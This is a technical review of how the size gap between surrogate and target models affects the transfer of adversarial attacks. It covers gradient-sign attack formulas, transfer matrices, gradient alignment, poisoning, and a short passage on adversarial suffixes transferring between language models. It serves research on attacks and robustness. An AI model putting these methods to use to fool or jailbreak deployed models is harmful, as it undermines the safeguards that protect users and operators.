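# How the size gap between surrogate and target models affects the transfer of adversarial attacks

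## Surrogates, targets and what "size" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces a well-known case in which a classifier labels a photograph a gibbon although it still looks like a panda. In text, the change may be a string of characters added to a prompt.

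Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, even when the other network had a different number of layers or was trained on different images.

Transfer attacks rely on that last finding. An attacker often cannot read the weights (the learned numbers) of the model they want to fool, but they can download a published model or train one on similar data, build the attack there, and then use the finished input on the model they want to fool. The model the attacker builds the attack on is the surrogate, which many papers call the source model. The model they use the finished attack on is the target, and they build the attack without using its weights. The two often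 differ in size, since the models an attacker can afford to run tend to be smaller than the ones worth attacking.

An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested two common attacks. The targeted versions never reached 3% success, while the untargeted versions fooled one of the target networks more than 85% of the time. Comparing a targeted result for one model size with an untargeted result for another therefore gives no information about the effect of size.

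The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255. Zhao and colleagues allow 16/255, about 6% of the range. The budget strongly affects transfer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. The number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%.

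### The gradient-sign attacks

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image so that the loss rises. The quantity they need is the input gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into the fast gradient sign method:

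$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the input gradient. The attacker computes the gradient once, throws away its magnitudes, keeps only the plus or minus sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. For a targeted attack on a class $t$, the attacker subtracts instead, and so lowers the loss for the wrong label:

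$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ input values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, because all the changes push the sum in the same direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With a hypothetical average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 to each value, the sum moves by about 10.5, even though no single pixel changes visibly.

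The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues write it as

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\Big\}$$

where α is the step size and the Clip operation pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. They moved each pixel by one unit out of 255 per step, which at a budget of 16 meant 20 steps. A single step with α equal to ε gives back the one-step attack.

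Iterating makes the attack stronger on the surrogate. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues at a budget of 16, the one-step attack caused errors on 62 to 70% of images on the surrogate, and the iterated attack on 73 to 79%. It is less clear which attack transfers better. Kurakin and colleagues found that the one-step attack did. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that the iterated attack did for most pairs of networks, with exceptions where surrogate and target had very different designs.

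### Two ways to count a transfer

A transfer rate is the share of attacks built on the surrogate that succeed on the target. Some researchers include attacks that failed on the surrogate, while others report the rate only among attacks that fooled it. The two conventions can rank the same pair of surrogates in opposite orders, as in this example with invented numbers.

| | Surrogate P | Surrogate Q |
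|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fooled the surrogate | 500 | 950 |
| Fooled the surrogate and the target | 300 | 475 |
| Fooled the target only | 20 | 5 |
| Transfer rate over all images | 32% | 48% |
| Transfer rate over images that fooled the surrogate | 60% | 50% |

P is the better surrogate for an attacker who can check each image first and has plenty to choose from, while Q is better for one who has to make a fixed set of images work. If P were a small network and Q a large one, a paper could use the same experiment to report either that small surrogates transfer better or that they transfer worse.

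Real data also show that the ranking of two targets can depend on which images are counted, though the differences are small. Kurakin and colleagues used one Inception v3 network (an image classifier from Google) as the surrogate for an iterated attack, and measured transfer to a second copy of that network and to a variant with a different activation function. Among images that fooled the surrogate, the transfer rate was 41% for the copy and 44% for the variant. Over all images, it was 50% for the copy and 47% for the variant.

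Their count over all images also includes pictures that the target would have got wrong without any attack. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassifies about a fifth of the clean pictures in ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem on ImageNet by attacking only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly, then counting all of them. Zhao and colleagues do much the same, and regard success on the surrogate as irrelevant to transferability.

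The choice hardly matters when an attack almost always fools its own surrogate. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tuned their attacks close to that success rate for their tests of transfer between models of the same type.

### Five meanings of size

The simplest measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the weights and other values learned in training. Wu and colleagues use it as a rough stand-in for capacity, the range of functions a network could learn. From here on, "size gap" means a difference in parameter count unless another measure is named.

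Depth is the number of layers. Wu and colleagues varied it on handwritten digits, using networks whose hidden layers were all 500 units wide. Going from two hidden layers to eight quadruples the depth but multiplies the number of parameters by only about 3.3, from roughly 650,000 to 2.15 million (calculated from the layer sizes).

Width is the number of units or filters in each layer. Kurakin and colleagues varied only the width of Inception v3, multiplying the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The number of weights between two layers depends on the widths of both, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters. Kurakin and colleagues had also tried a deeper network, but considered the width experiment better controlled because adding depth had changed many things about the architecture at once.

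Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data processed, so a small network trained for a long time can require more compute than a large one trained briefly. People often rank language models by compute when the developer has not published a parameter count.

Effective complexity describes how irregular a model's learned function is, and it can change while the parameter count stays the same. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained two versions of a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units, one without regularisation and one with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours smoother functions. Both had about 42,000 parameters, but the regularised one had smaller input gradients. Demontis and colleagues caution that effective complexity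 is comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm, so a linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable.

### What changes along with size

Researchers rarely compare two models that differ only in size. Most often, the models also differ in accuracy. In the width experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy on clean images kept rising as the network grew, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy on attacked images to accuracy on clean ones.

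Differences in accuracy can also confound comparisons of surrogate size. Wu and colleagues attacked a DenseNet on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 from two surrogates. One-step attacks made on LeNet, an old and simple design with 76.9% accuracy, fooled the DenseNet 28.7% of the time, while those made on ResNet-20, with 92.4% accuracy, fooled it 71.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues think LeNet did worse probably because it had learned the task badly, so the gap may not be an effect of size.

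Training data usually changes as well, because larger models tend to be trained on more of it. One remedy is to compare only models that match on everything else. When *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests how architecture affects transfer between classifiers that detect faked faces, it keeps the pretraining and training data of both surrogate and target fixed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses 36 image architectures, each with and without adversarial training (training on attacked images), which gives 72 models and 5,184 possible surrogate-target pairs. It tests a subset chosen to separate the effects of architecture, training type and capacity.

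Input resolution is easier to overlook. Zhao and colleagues feed Inception v3 images of 299 by 299 pixels and their other networks images of 224 by 224. The larger images have 78% more input values, so on the linear argument above, the same perturbation budget can do more damage, whatever the number of parameters. If a surrogate and its target take different resolutions, the attacked image also has to be resized, which alters the perturbation.

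Finally, models differ in how they are trained to resist misuse or attack. Language-model developers apply safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and its kind and amount vary between developers and releases. For image classifiers the nearest equivalent is adversarial training, and Goodfellow and colleagues give an early example of how much it can matter. Attacks generated with their ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on an adversarially trained one, while attacks in the reverse direction caused 40.9%. The adversarially trained network also had 1,600 units per layer, compared with 240 in the standard design for the task, so someone who knew only the widths might attribute the difference in error rates to size.

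### The transfer matrix

In a transfer matrix, each row is a surrogate, each column is a target, and each cell holds the transfer rate for that pair. Papernot and colleagues built one for different types of classifier. Depending on the surrogate, their decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of attacked images, while their neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

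Size can affect the rates in such a matrix in three ways. A *surrogate effect* means that some surrogates make attacks that work better on every target, so their rows are higher. A *target effect* means that some targets better resist attacks from every surrogate, so their columns are lower. A *distance effect* means that models of different sizes share fewer weaknesses, so rates fall as the size gap grows. The invented matrix below contains all three effects. Each diagonal cell pairs two separately trained networks of the same size, so no network attacks itself.

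| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 46% | 39% | 32% |
| **Medium** | 37% | 38% | 31% |
| **Large** | 28% | 29% | 30% |

Attacks from small surrogates transfer better by 10 points, averaging 39% in the top row against 29% in the bottom row. Small targets are easier to attack by 6 points, with an average of 37% in the left column and 31% in the right. Each step in size between surrogate and target lowers transfer by another 4 points.

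Larger targets are harder to fool, but the bottom row alone would suggest the opposite. Attacks from the large surrogate do slightly better as the target grows, rising from 28% to 30%, because the loss from the size gap shrinks faster than the targets' resistance grows.

Published matrices show the same patterns, though seldom so cleanly. Among the networks that Wu and colleagues compared, iterated attacks made on either of two VGG networks fooled the other more than 90% of the time, but attacks from one of them fooled a DenseNet only 15.9% of the time. That drop is due to the distance between the networks' designs rather than their sizes. Attacks from the DenseNet on the same VGG network succeeded 58.7% of the time, and distance cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions.

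*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies models that compare satellite images over time and finds that the best surrogates were not always the easiest models to fool. A model's effect as a surrogate therefore needs to be measured separately from its effect as a target. For language models, *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that adversarial suffixes built on Mistral had a 72% success rate on NeuralChat, a model of the same lineage, while suffixes built on NeuralChat had a 25% success rate on Mistral. It attributes such asymmetries to differences in how robust the targets are.

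Some transfer matrices have success rates so high that an effect of size has little room to appear. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which attacks medical-image classifiers, every pairing of different vision transformers has a success rate between 91.1% and 93.4%.

A fair comparison between rows also requires attacks with the same amount of distortion. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues included two digit classifiers in their matrix, one with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and one with 200. Attacks from the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger, and attacks from the larger caused 20.3% on the smaller. The transfer was real, since random noise stronger than either attack caused no errors on these two networks. But each attack used as much distortion as it needed to fool its own surrogate, an average of 0.058 for the smaller network and 0.065 for the larger, and this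 difference may account for some of the gap in error rates.

With a fixed budget and a matrix like the invented one, three questions about size become precise:

- Do attacks from small models work less well on large ones? This means reading along the row of a small surrogate, where the target and distance effects mix.
- Do larger surrogates make better attacks? This means reading down a single column, where the surrogate and distance effects mix.
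- Does small-to-large transfer differ from large-to-small within one family? This means comparing two cells that mirror each other across the diagonal. If distance costs the same in both directions it cancels, and what remains is the surrogate effect minus the target effect: 32% against 28% in the invented matrix, or 10 points less 6.

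## What decides whether an attack carries over

An attacker who has only the surrogate can work out which change to an image raises the surrogate's loss. The same change fools the target if it also raises the target's loss enough to change its answer. Demontis and colleagues derived a formula that estimates this rise for small changes from the input gradients of the two models. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a size gap can affect transfer only by changing the quantities the formula does include.

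### The gain in loss, to first order

Take one image $x$ with its correct label. Let $g_S$ be the surrogate's input gradient for that image and $g_T$ the target's. If the attacker adds a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss changes by about

$$\Delta J_T \approx \delta \cdot g_T$$

The dot product multiplies the change in each pixel by the target's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The sum is a first-order, or linear, approximation of the change in the target's loss, since it treats the gradient as constant around the image.

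The attacker does not know $g_T$, but can maximise the same expression for the surrogate, $\delta \cdot g_S$. Suppose for now that the budget ε limits the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) and not the change to each pixel. The best choice is then to spend the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \frac{g_S}{\lVert g_S \rVert}$$

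where $\lVert g_S \rVert$ is the length, or norm, of the gradient. Putting this perturbation into the first formula gives

$$\Delta J_T \approx \epsilon \, \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert} = \epsilon \, \lVert g_T \rVert \, R, \qquad R = \frac{g_S \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S \rVert \, \lVert g_T \rVert}$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the attack lowers the target's loss.

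The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate with steeper gradients does not make a stronger attack. An attacker with the target's own weights would have an alignment of 1 and gain $\epsilon \lVert g_T \rVert$, which is the upper bound Demontis and colleagues give for a transfer attack. $R$ is the fraction of this bound that an attacker gets with a surrogate.

With a per-pixel budget, the best choice is the fast gradient sign method, and the gain becomes

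$$\Delta J_T \approx \epsilon \; \mathrm{sign}(g_S) \cdot g_T = \epsilon \, \lVert g_T \rVert_1 \, A, \qquad A = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_S) \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T \rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert g_T \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient. $A$ plays the part of the alignment. It equals the share of the target's gradient that lies on pixels where the two signs agree, minus the share on pixels where they disagree. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 65% of the target's gradient, $A$ is 0.30.

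Suppose a small model has a gradient norm of 4, a large one has a gradient norm of 2, their gradients have an alignment of 0.3, and ε is 1 (all invented numbers). To first order, an attack from small to large raises the large model's loss by 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and an attack from large to small raises the small model's loss by 1 × 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The angle between two gradients does not depend on which model is the surrogate, so the alignment is the same in both directions and the difference comes entirely from the size of the target's gradient.

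The cosine is the same in both directions, but the per-pixel quantity $A$ can differ. For example, if an image has two pixels and the two models' gradients are (3, 1) and (1, −2), attacking the second model from the first gives $A$ = −0.33, so the attack backfires, while attacking the first from the second gives $A$ = 0.5. Averaging over thousands of pixels may shrink such differences but need not remove them.

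### The margin

A rise in loss changes the answer only if it is large enough. Demontis and colleagues work with two-class problems, in which the classifier outputs a score and the sign of the score decides the class. Their loss is the score multiplied by −1 for one class and by +1 for the other, so it is below zero when the classifier is right and above zero when it is wrong. The margin, $m$, is how far below zero the loss starts. In the first-order account, the attack succeeds when

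$$\epsilon \, \lVert g_T \rVert \, R > m$$

In the worked example, suppose the margin is 0.5 for the large model and 1.5 for the small one. The attack from small to large succeeds because its gain in loss, 0.6, exceeds 0.5. The attack from large to small has a larger gain, 1.2, but fails because that is less than 1.5.

The margin also explains why gradient size alone is a poor guide to which of two dissimilar models is weaker. Doubling every score that a classifier outputs doubles both its gradients and its margins, but its answers and the budget needed to change them stay the same. Among the handwritten-digit classifiers that Demontis and colleagues trained, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients, yet two other linear classifiers made more errors under attack.

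If a direct attack on the target succeeds at a budget $b$, a transfer attack needs about $b/R$, where $R$ is the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's. For example, if a direct attack succeeds at 0.5/255 and the alignment is only 0.05, a transfer attack needs about 10/255, which is still below the common limit of 16/255. Ordinary image networks often have poorly aligned gradients. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) describes the alignment of standard networks, those without adversarial training, as typically negligible.

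Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, start from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where a model's answer changes. An attack transfers if the original and altered images lie on opposite sides of one of the target's boundaries. They point out that similarity between two models' boundaries, like distance, is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why attacks transfer better from one model to the other than in reverse. The first-order account is compatible with this because it combines alignment, which is also symmetric, with the target's own gradient and margin, which can change when the models swap roles.

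They also measured how much transfer varies between networks of the same size. They trained 101 copies of the network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, built attacks on one copy and tried them on the other 100. Their attack places the altered image very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Every attack fooled the surrogate, and on average 36% also fooled a given copy when any wrong answer counted. They also built matching attacks on two such copies. When they excluded attacks that fooled no target, the two attacks in a pair had the same outcome only 27% of the time. A study that trains one network of each size could therefore mistake differences caused by the random starting weights for an effect of size.

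### Experiments on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues turned the first-order account into two measurements, the size of the target's input gradient and the gradient alignment. They added the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given image changes when someone trains the surrogate again on a different sample of the same kind of data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[J_S^2\big] - \big(\mathbb{E}_D[J_S]\big)^2$$

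Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over training samples, so $V$ is the ordinary variance. $V$ matters for an attack that climbs the surrogate's loss step by step, although it does not appear in the formula for a single small step. A surrogate with an irregular loss has many small peaks near the original image, and the attack may stop on one of them. If that peak arose by chance from the training sample, the target is unlikely to have one in the same place.

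Their main test used images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9 from the standard MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, attacked 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment ten times. The budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A length of 2, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about 18/255.

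They trained two versions of each of five kinds of classifier, a weakly regularised one they call high-complexity and a strongly regularised one they call low-complexity. Three kinds were linear: a support vector machine (SVM, which looks for the widest gap between the classes), logistic regression and ridge regression. The other two were an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives it a curved boundary, and the small neural network described earlier. They chose settings that gave similar accuracy on clean images, with errors of 1 to 3%, so differences in accuracy explain little of what follows.

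| Classifier | Error under direct attack, length 1: weak / strong regularisation | Average transfer rate as surrogate, length 2: weak / strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% / 19% | 22% / 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% / 60% | 31% / 51% |
| Ridge regression | 100% / 83% | 21% / 43% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 17% / 10% | 57% / 68% |
| Neural network | 31% / 21% | 56% / 66% |

The middle column covers attacks in which the attacker has the target model's weights. The transfer rates in the right-hand column are averages over twelve targets, the ten models in the table and two random forests (collections of decision trees). These rates include every test image, including those for which the attack failed on the surrogate and the few that a target would have misclassified without an attack.

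For all five classifiers, the strongly regularised version was harder to fool as a target and made better attacks as a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all these comparisons at length 1. In a two-sided binomial test on ten repetitions, a p-value that low means all ten runs went the same way.

The best surrogates also needed little data. With surrogates trained on a fifth of the images, the average transfer rate of the strongly regularised linear SVM at length 2 fell only from 69% to 64%, while that of the weakly regularised one rose from 22% to 41%. This may be because the standard SVM training objective adds up the loss over all training images, so the penalty on large weights has more influence when there are fewer images.

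Low-complexity surrogates require larger changes to an image before they misclassify it. For one example digit, the smallest change that fooled the strongly regularised linear SVM had a length of 1.7, against 0.45 for the weakly regularised one. The comparison of surrogates is fair because Demontis and colleagues gave every surrogate the same distortion budget and kept raising the loss within it, rather than stopping at the smallest successful change.

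The two neural networks are the closest test of the first-order account. The table gives the error on the target at length 2, with the gradient alignment in brackets.

| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| **No weight decay** | 60% (0.65) | 46% (0.68) |
| **Weight decay** | 67% (0.68) | 58% (0.80) |

The mixed pairs have the same alignment, 0.68, in both directions, but attacks from the regularised network caused a 67% error rate on the unregularised one, and attacks in the reverse direction caused 46%. The formula predicts such a difference because the regularised network has smaller input gradients. The two networks are the same size, but if someone had labelled the regularised network "small" because its function is simpler, the 21-point gap would have looked like an effect of size.

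Alignment tracked transfer closely across all pairs of models. Demontis and colleagues divided the error from each transfer attack by the error from a direct attack on the same target, which removes most of the effect of the target's own weakness. At length 1, the correlation between this ratio and alignment was 0.91.

### Why regularised surrogates align better

The diagonal cells in the table of neural networks are below 1 because the surrogate and the target were trained on different images. The differences are much larger for the linear SVM, where two weakly regularised copies had an alignment of only 0.14 and two strongly regularised copies had 0.88. A mixed pair had 0.35 or 0.32, depending on which version was the surrogate, so a weakly regularised SVM aligns better with a strongly regularised one than with another weakly regularised one.

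A simple model that is not in the paper fits these figures. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a part that any training sample would produce and a random part that depends on the sample. If the random parts of two models are unrelated, the alignment of a mixed pair should be the square root of the product of the two like-with-like alignments. This gives √(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35 for the linear SVM and 0.36 for logistic regression, against measured values of 0.37 and 0.35. For the neural networks it gives 0.72, against a measured 0.68.

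In this model, regularising the surrogate removes noise from its gradient, which raises its alignment with every target. This is a surrogate effect, as defined earlier. A distance effect would make alignment lower than predicted. The shortfall is almost zero for the linear models and small for the neural networks. But the models in each pair differ only in regularisation, so these figures don't show how much alignment two networks lose when they differ in depth or width.

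### Malware and poisoned training data

The same pattern held, less clearly, for malware. Demontis and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android applications. They described each application by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious application but remove none, so that the program would still work. They measured success by the share of malicious applications that the classifier accepted when set to reject 0.5% of legitimate ones.

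With 30 added features, the average transfer rate over all attacked applications was 43% for the weakly regularised linear SVM and 62% for the strongly regularised one. The gap was much smaller for the weakly and strongly regularised neural networks, which had identical layers of 200 units and rates of 58% and 62%. The correlation between alignment and the ratio of transfer error to direct error, measured at five added features, fell to 0.69. This is probably because switching a feature from no to yes is a large step, while the formula assumes small ones.

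The alignment on this dataset was also far from symmetric, at 0.44 from the strongly regularised ridge classifier to the weakly regularised linear SVM and 0.10 the other way. A cosine would be the same in both directions, but Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment changes with the type of budget. The attacker here spends the budget on the few features with the largest gradients in the surrogate. Those features may matter to the target even when the target's own most important features do not matter to the surrogate.

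Demontis and colleagues used their third dataset, the face collection LFW, only for poisoning, in which the attacker inserts altered examples into the target's training data. On the MNIST digits, the best surrogates for poisoning were mostly those whose regularisation matched the target's. On LFW, with 300 training images and poisoned examples making up 20% of the training data, the weakly and strongly regularised surrogates differed by at most 3 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. The finding that low-complexity surrogates have an advantage therefore applies to attacks on finished models, and they give attackers different advice for poisoning.

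### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same along the whole perturbation. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that share few weaknesses, gives a way to bound the error. If the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, the true change in loss differs from the linear estimate by at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. In the worked example, the attack from small to large had an estimated gain of 0.6 at ε = 1. With β = 1, the true gain lies between 0.1 and 1.1. With β = 2, it lies between −0.4 and 1.6, so the attack could raise or lower the target's loss.

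The approximation's possible error grows with the square of the budget, while the estimated gain grows linearly. Demontis and colleagues expect the approximation to hold for larger perturbations when the model is linear or strongly regularised, because its curvature is then small. The approximation is harder to justify for large image networks, where a budget of 16/255 per pixel on a 224 by 224 colour image allows a perturbation with a length of about 24 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, compared with a maximum of 5 in the experiment on digits.

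Curvature can also let attacks transfer between models whose gradients are poorly aligned. *TRS* gives the example of two models whose gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere but whose decision boundaries are very close together, so an attack that crosses one boundary also crosses the other. The paper's proof that transfer must be low requires both nearly perpendicular gradients and smooth models.

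High transfer is also hard to guarantee. The lower bound in *TRS* has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - R_{\min}}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest alignment over all inputs. When the attack nearly always fools the surrogate and the correction for curvature and margin is small, $k$ is about 1.4 and $C$ is at most 1. The bound is then negative whenever $R_{\min}$ is under 0.5, so it guarantees nothing for most of the pairs that Demontis and colleagues measured.

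Iterated attacks also weaken the link between alignment and transfer, because after the first step the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient at images that have already changed, while alignment is usually measured at the original image. The first-order bound also implies that an attack from a surrogate can never beat a direct attack on the target, but this is not always true. In one poisoning test on digits, with 20% poisoned data, a direct attack on a weakly regularised linear SVM produced a 34% error rate, while an attack built on a strongly regularised ridge classifier produced 41% on the same SVM. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own irregular loss does.

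A decision tree's output is constant until some input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts that attacks on random forests will have no effect. Yet at length 1, attacks from the ten surrogates caused error rates of 43 to 54% on the random forests that classified digits. Many thresholds were very close to the values of unaltered pixels. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had moved that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, where the attacker changes only a few features, the random forests accepted at most 15% of the attacked applications.

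### Complexity and parameter count

Demontis and colleagues conclude that low-complexity surrogates make better attacks and that high-complexity targets are easier to fool. They define complexity as a learning algorithm's capacity to fit its training data, and name both the number of neurons and the strength of regularisation as ways to control it. Their neural network experiments varied only the regularisation, so the results do not show whether smaller models make better attacks or whether larger ones are easier to fool.

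Two papers could both report that simpler surrogates transfer better and still disagree about which of two networks is the better surrogate, because complexity can mean either parameter count or how irregular the learned function is. Suppose one network has 40,000 parameters and no regularisation, and another has 4 million parameters and strong weight decay. By parameter count, the small network is simpler and should be the better surrogate. But the large network may well have learned the less irregular function, and the findings on regularisation would then make it the better surrogate.

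The literature mixes the two meanings. *RobustBlack* (2024), which compares attacks on defended image classifiers, lists explanations for transfer that other researchers have proposed. One combines gradient similarity with smoothness of the loss. Another, about model capacity, is that attacks from simpler or shallower models transfer better to complex ones, which is partly a claim about depth.

Adding parameters to a network can change its input gradients, its margins and its alignment with other models. A larger network can represent more irregular functions, but training may not find one, so researchers have to measure whether input gradients grow or shrink at each width or depth. Alignment could rise if the larger network learns more of what all accurate models learn, or fall if it also fits more of the chance patterns in its training data. Theoretical bounds do not settle the matter because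 they have no term for size. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), the bound on an attack's failure across a range of targets depends mainly on how well the attack works on the surrogates, how sensitive that success is to small changes in the attacked image, and how much the surrogates and targets differ.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of making networks smoother and found that, even for regularisation, simpler surrogates do not always attack better.

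## How the size of the target classifier matters

Researchers can test whether larger classifiers resist transferred attacks better by generating attacked images on one surrogate and running the same images on targets of several sizes. Few studies set out to do this, but several published transfer matrices contain the comparison. Many of these matrices report the target's accuracy on attacked images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Larger classifiers usually also classify clean images more accurately, so the drop from clean accuracy is a better measure of resistance than accuracy under attack.

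### Widening a network

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that transfer weakens as networks grow. On MNIST digits, they started with a normally trained network that had 32 and 64 filters in its two convolutional layers, then doubled both numbers, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255.

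Each network was trained twice from different random starting weights, with one copy used as the surrogate and the other as the target, and the angle between the two copies' input gradients was measured for the same image. As a baseline, the angles between one network's gradients for two random images behaved as if the gradients were unrelated. The gradients of two normally trained copies were somewhat correlated. Doubling the filters slightly increased the target's accuracy on transferred attacks.

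Mądry and colleagues saw a larger change when they trained the networks on one-step attacks. The two copies' gradients became much less correlated, and accuracy on transferred attacks rose significantly. They also found that, along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, the target's loss began to rise soon after the surrogate's in normally trained pairs, but later and less steeply in adversarially trained pairs. In the first-order formula, both findings correspond to lower gradient alignment. Mądry and colleagues attribute the drop in correlation to capacity as well as training, but in the digit experiments training had the clearer effect.

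Their second experiment used CIFAR-10 and a much bigger change in size. They compared a residual network, which they call simple, with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers and therefore nearly a hundred times as many parameters. They trained each on clean images, on one-step attacks, and on projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated gradient-sign attack that starts from a random point within the budget. The table gives the target's accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. "Adversarial" means trained on PGD, and the headings give accuracy on clean images.

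| Surrogate | Simple target, normal (92.7%) | Wide target, normal (95.2%) | Simple target, adversarial (79.4%) | Wide target, adversarial (87.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple, normal** | 6.6% | 10.9% | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| **Simple, adversarial** | 71.8% | 79.1% | 57.7% | 72.1% |
| **Wide, normal** | 1.4% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 86.0% |
| **Wide, adversarial** | 75.6% | 79.7% | 65.2% | 64.2% |

Mądry and colleagues support their conclusion by comparing pairs of adversarially trained networks. The target's accuracy under attack was 57.7% when both networks were simple and 64.2% when both were wide. Because the surrogate and the target grew together, this comparison cannot separate their effects. There may also be no difference in transfer to explain, since the simple target lost 21.7 points from its clean accuracy and the wide one lost 23.1, leaving them with 73% and 74% of their clean accuracy.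 With normal training, widening both networks made transfer stronger, and the wide target classified none of the attacked images correctly.

The same table can also be used to compare simple and wide targets attacked from the same surrogate. Including the networks trained on one-step attacks, which the table leaves out, there are six surrogates and three pairs of simple and wide targets. With a simple surrogate, the wide target had higher accuracy under attack in all nine comparisons and lost fewer points from its clean accuracy in eight. With a wide surrogate, the wide target lost fewer points in only four of nine. For example, attacks from the simple adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of the simple adversarially trained target by 21.7 points and that of the wide one by 15.2. Attacks from the wide adversarially trained surrogate lowered their accuracy by 14.2 and 23.1 points,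 respectively.

A wide target therefore had an advantage mainly when the surrogate was simple. If width alone protected the target, it would have helped against every surrogate, so much of the advantage seems to come from the size gap between the two models. Some of the smaller differences in attack success may also be due to chance, since Katzir and Elovici found that retraining a network from new starting weights can change which attacks fool it.

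### Small gradients that hide weakness

In the first-order formula, an attack gains less against a target with smaller input gradients, so larger targets should be harder to fool if widening a network shrinks its gradients. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tested this with a network of four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They varied the number of filters and trained the networks normally on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. To remove the effect of clean accuracy, they attacked only images that each network classified correctly.

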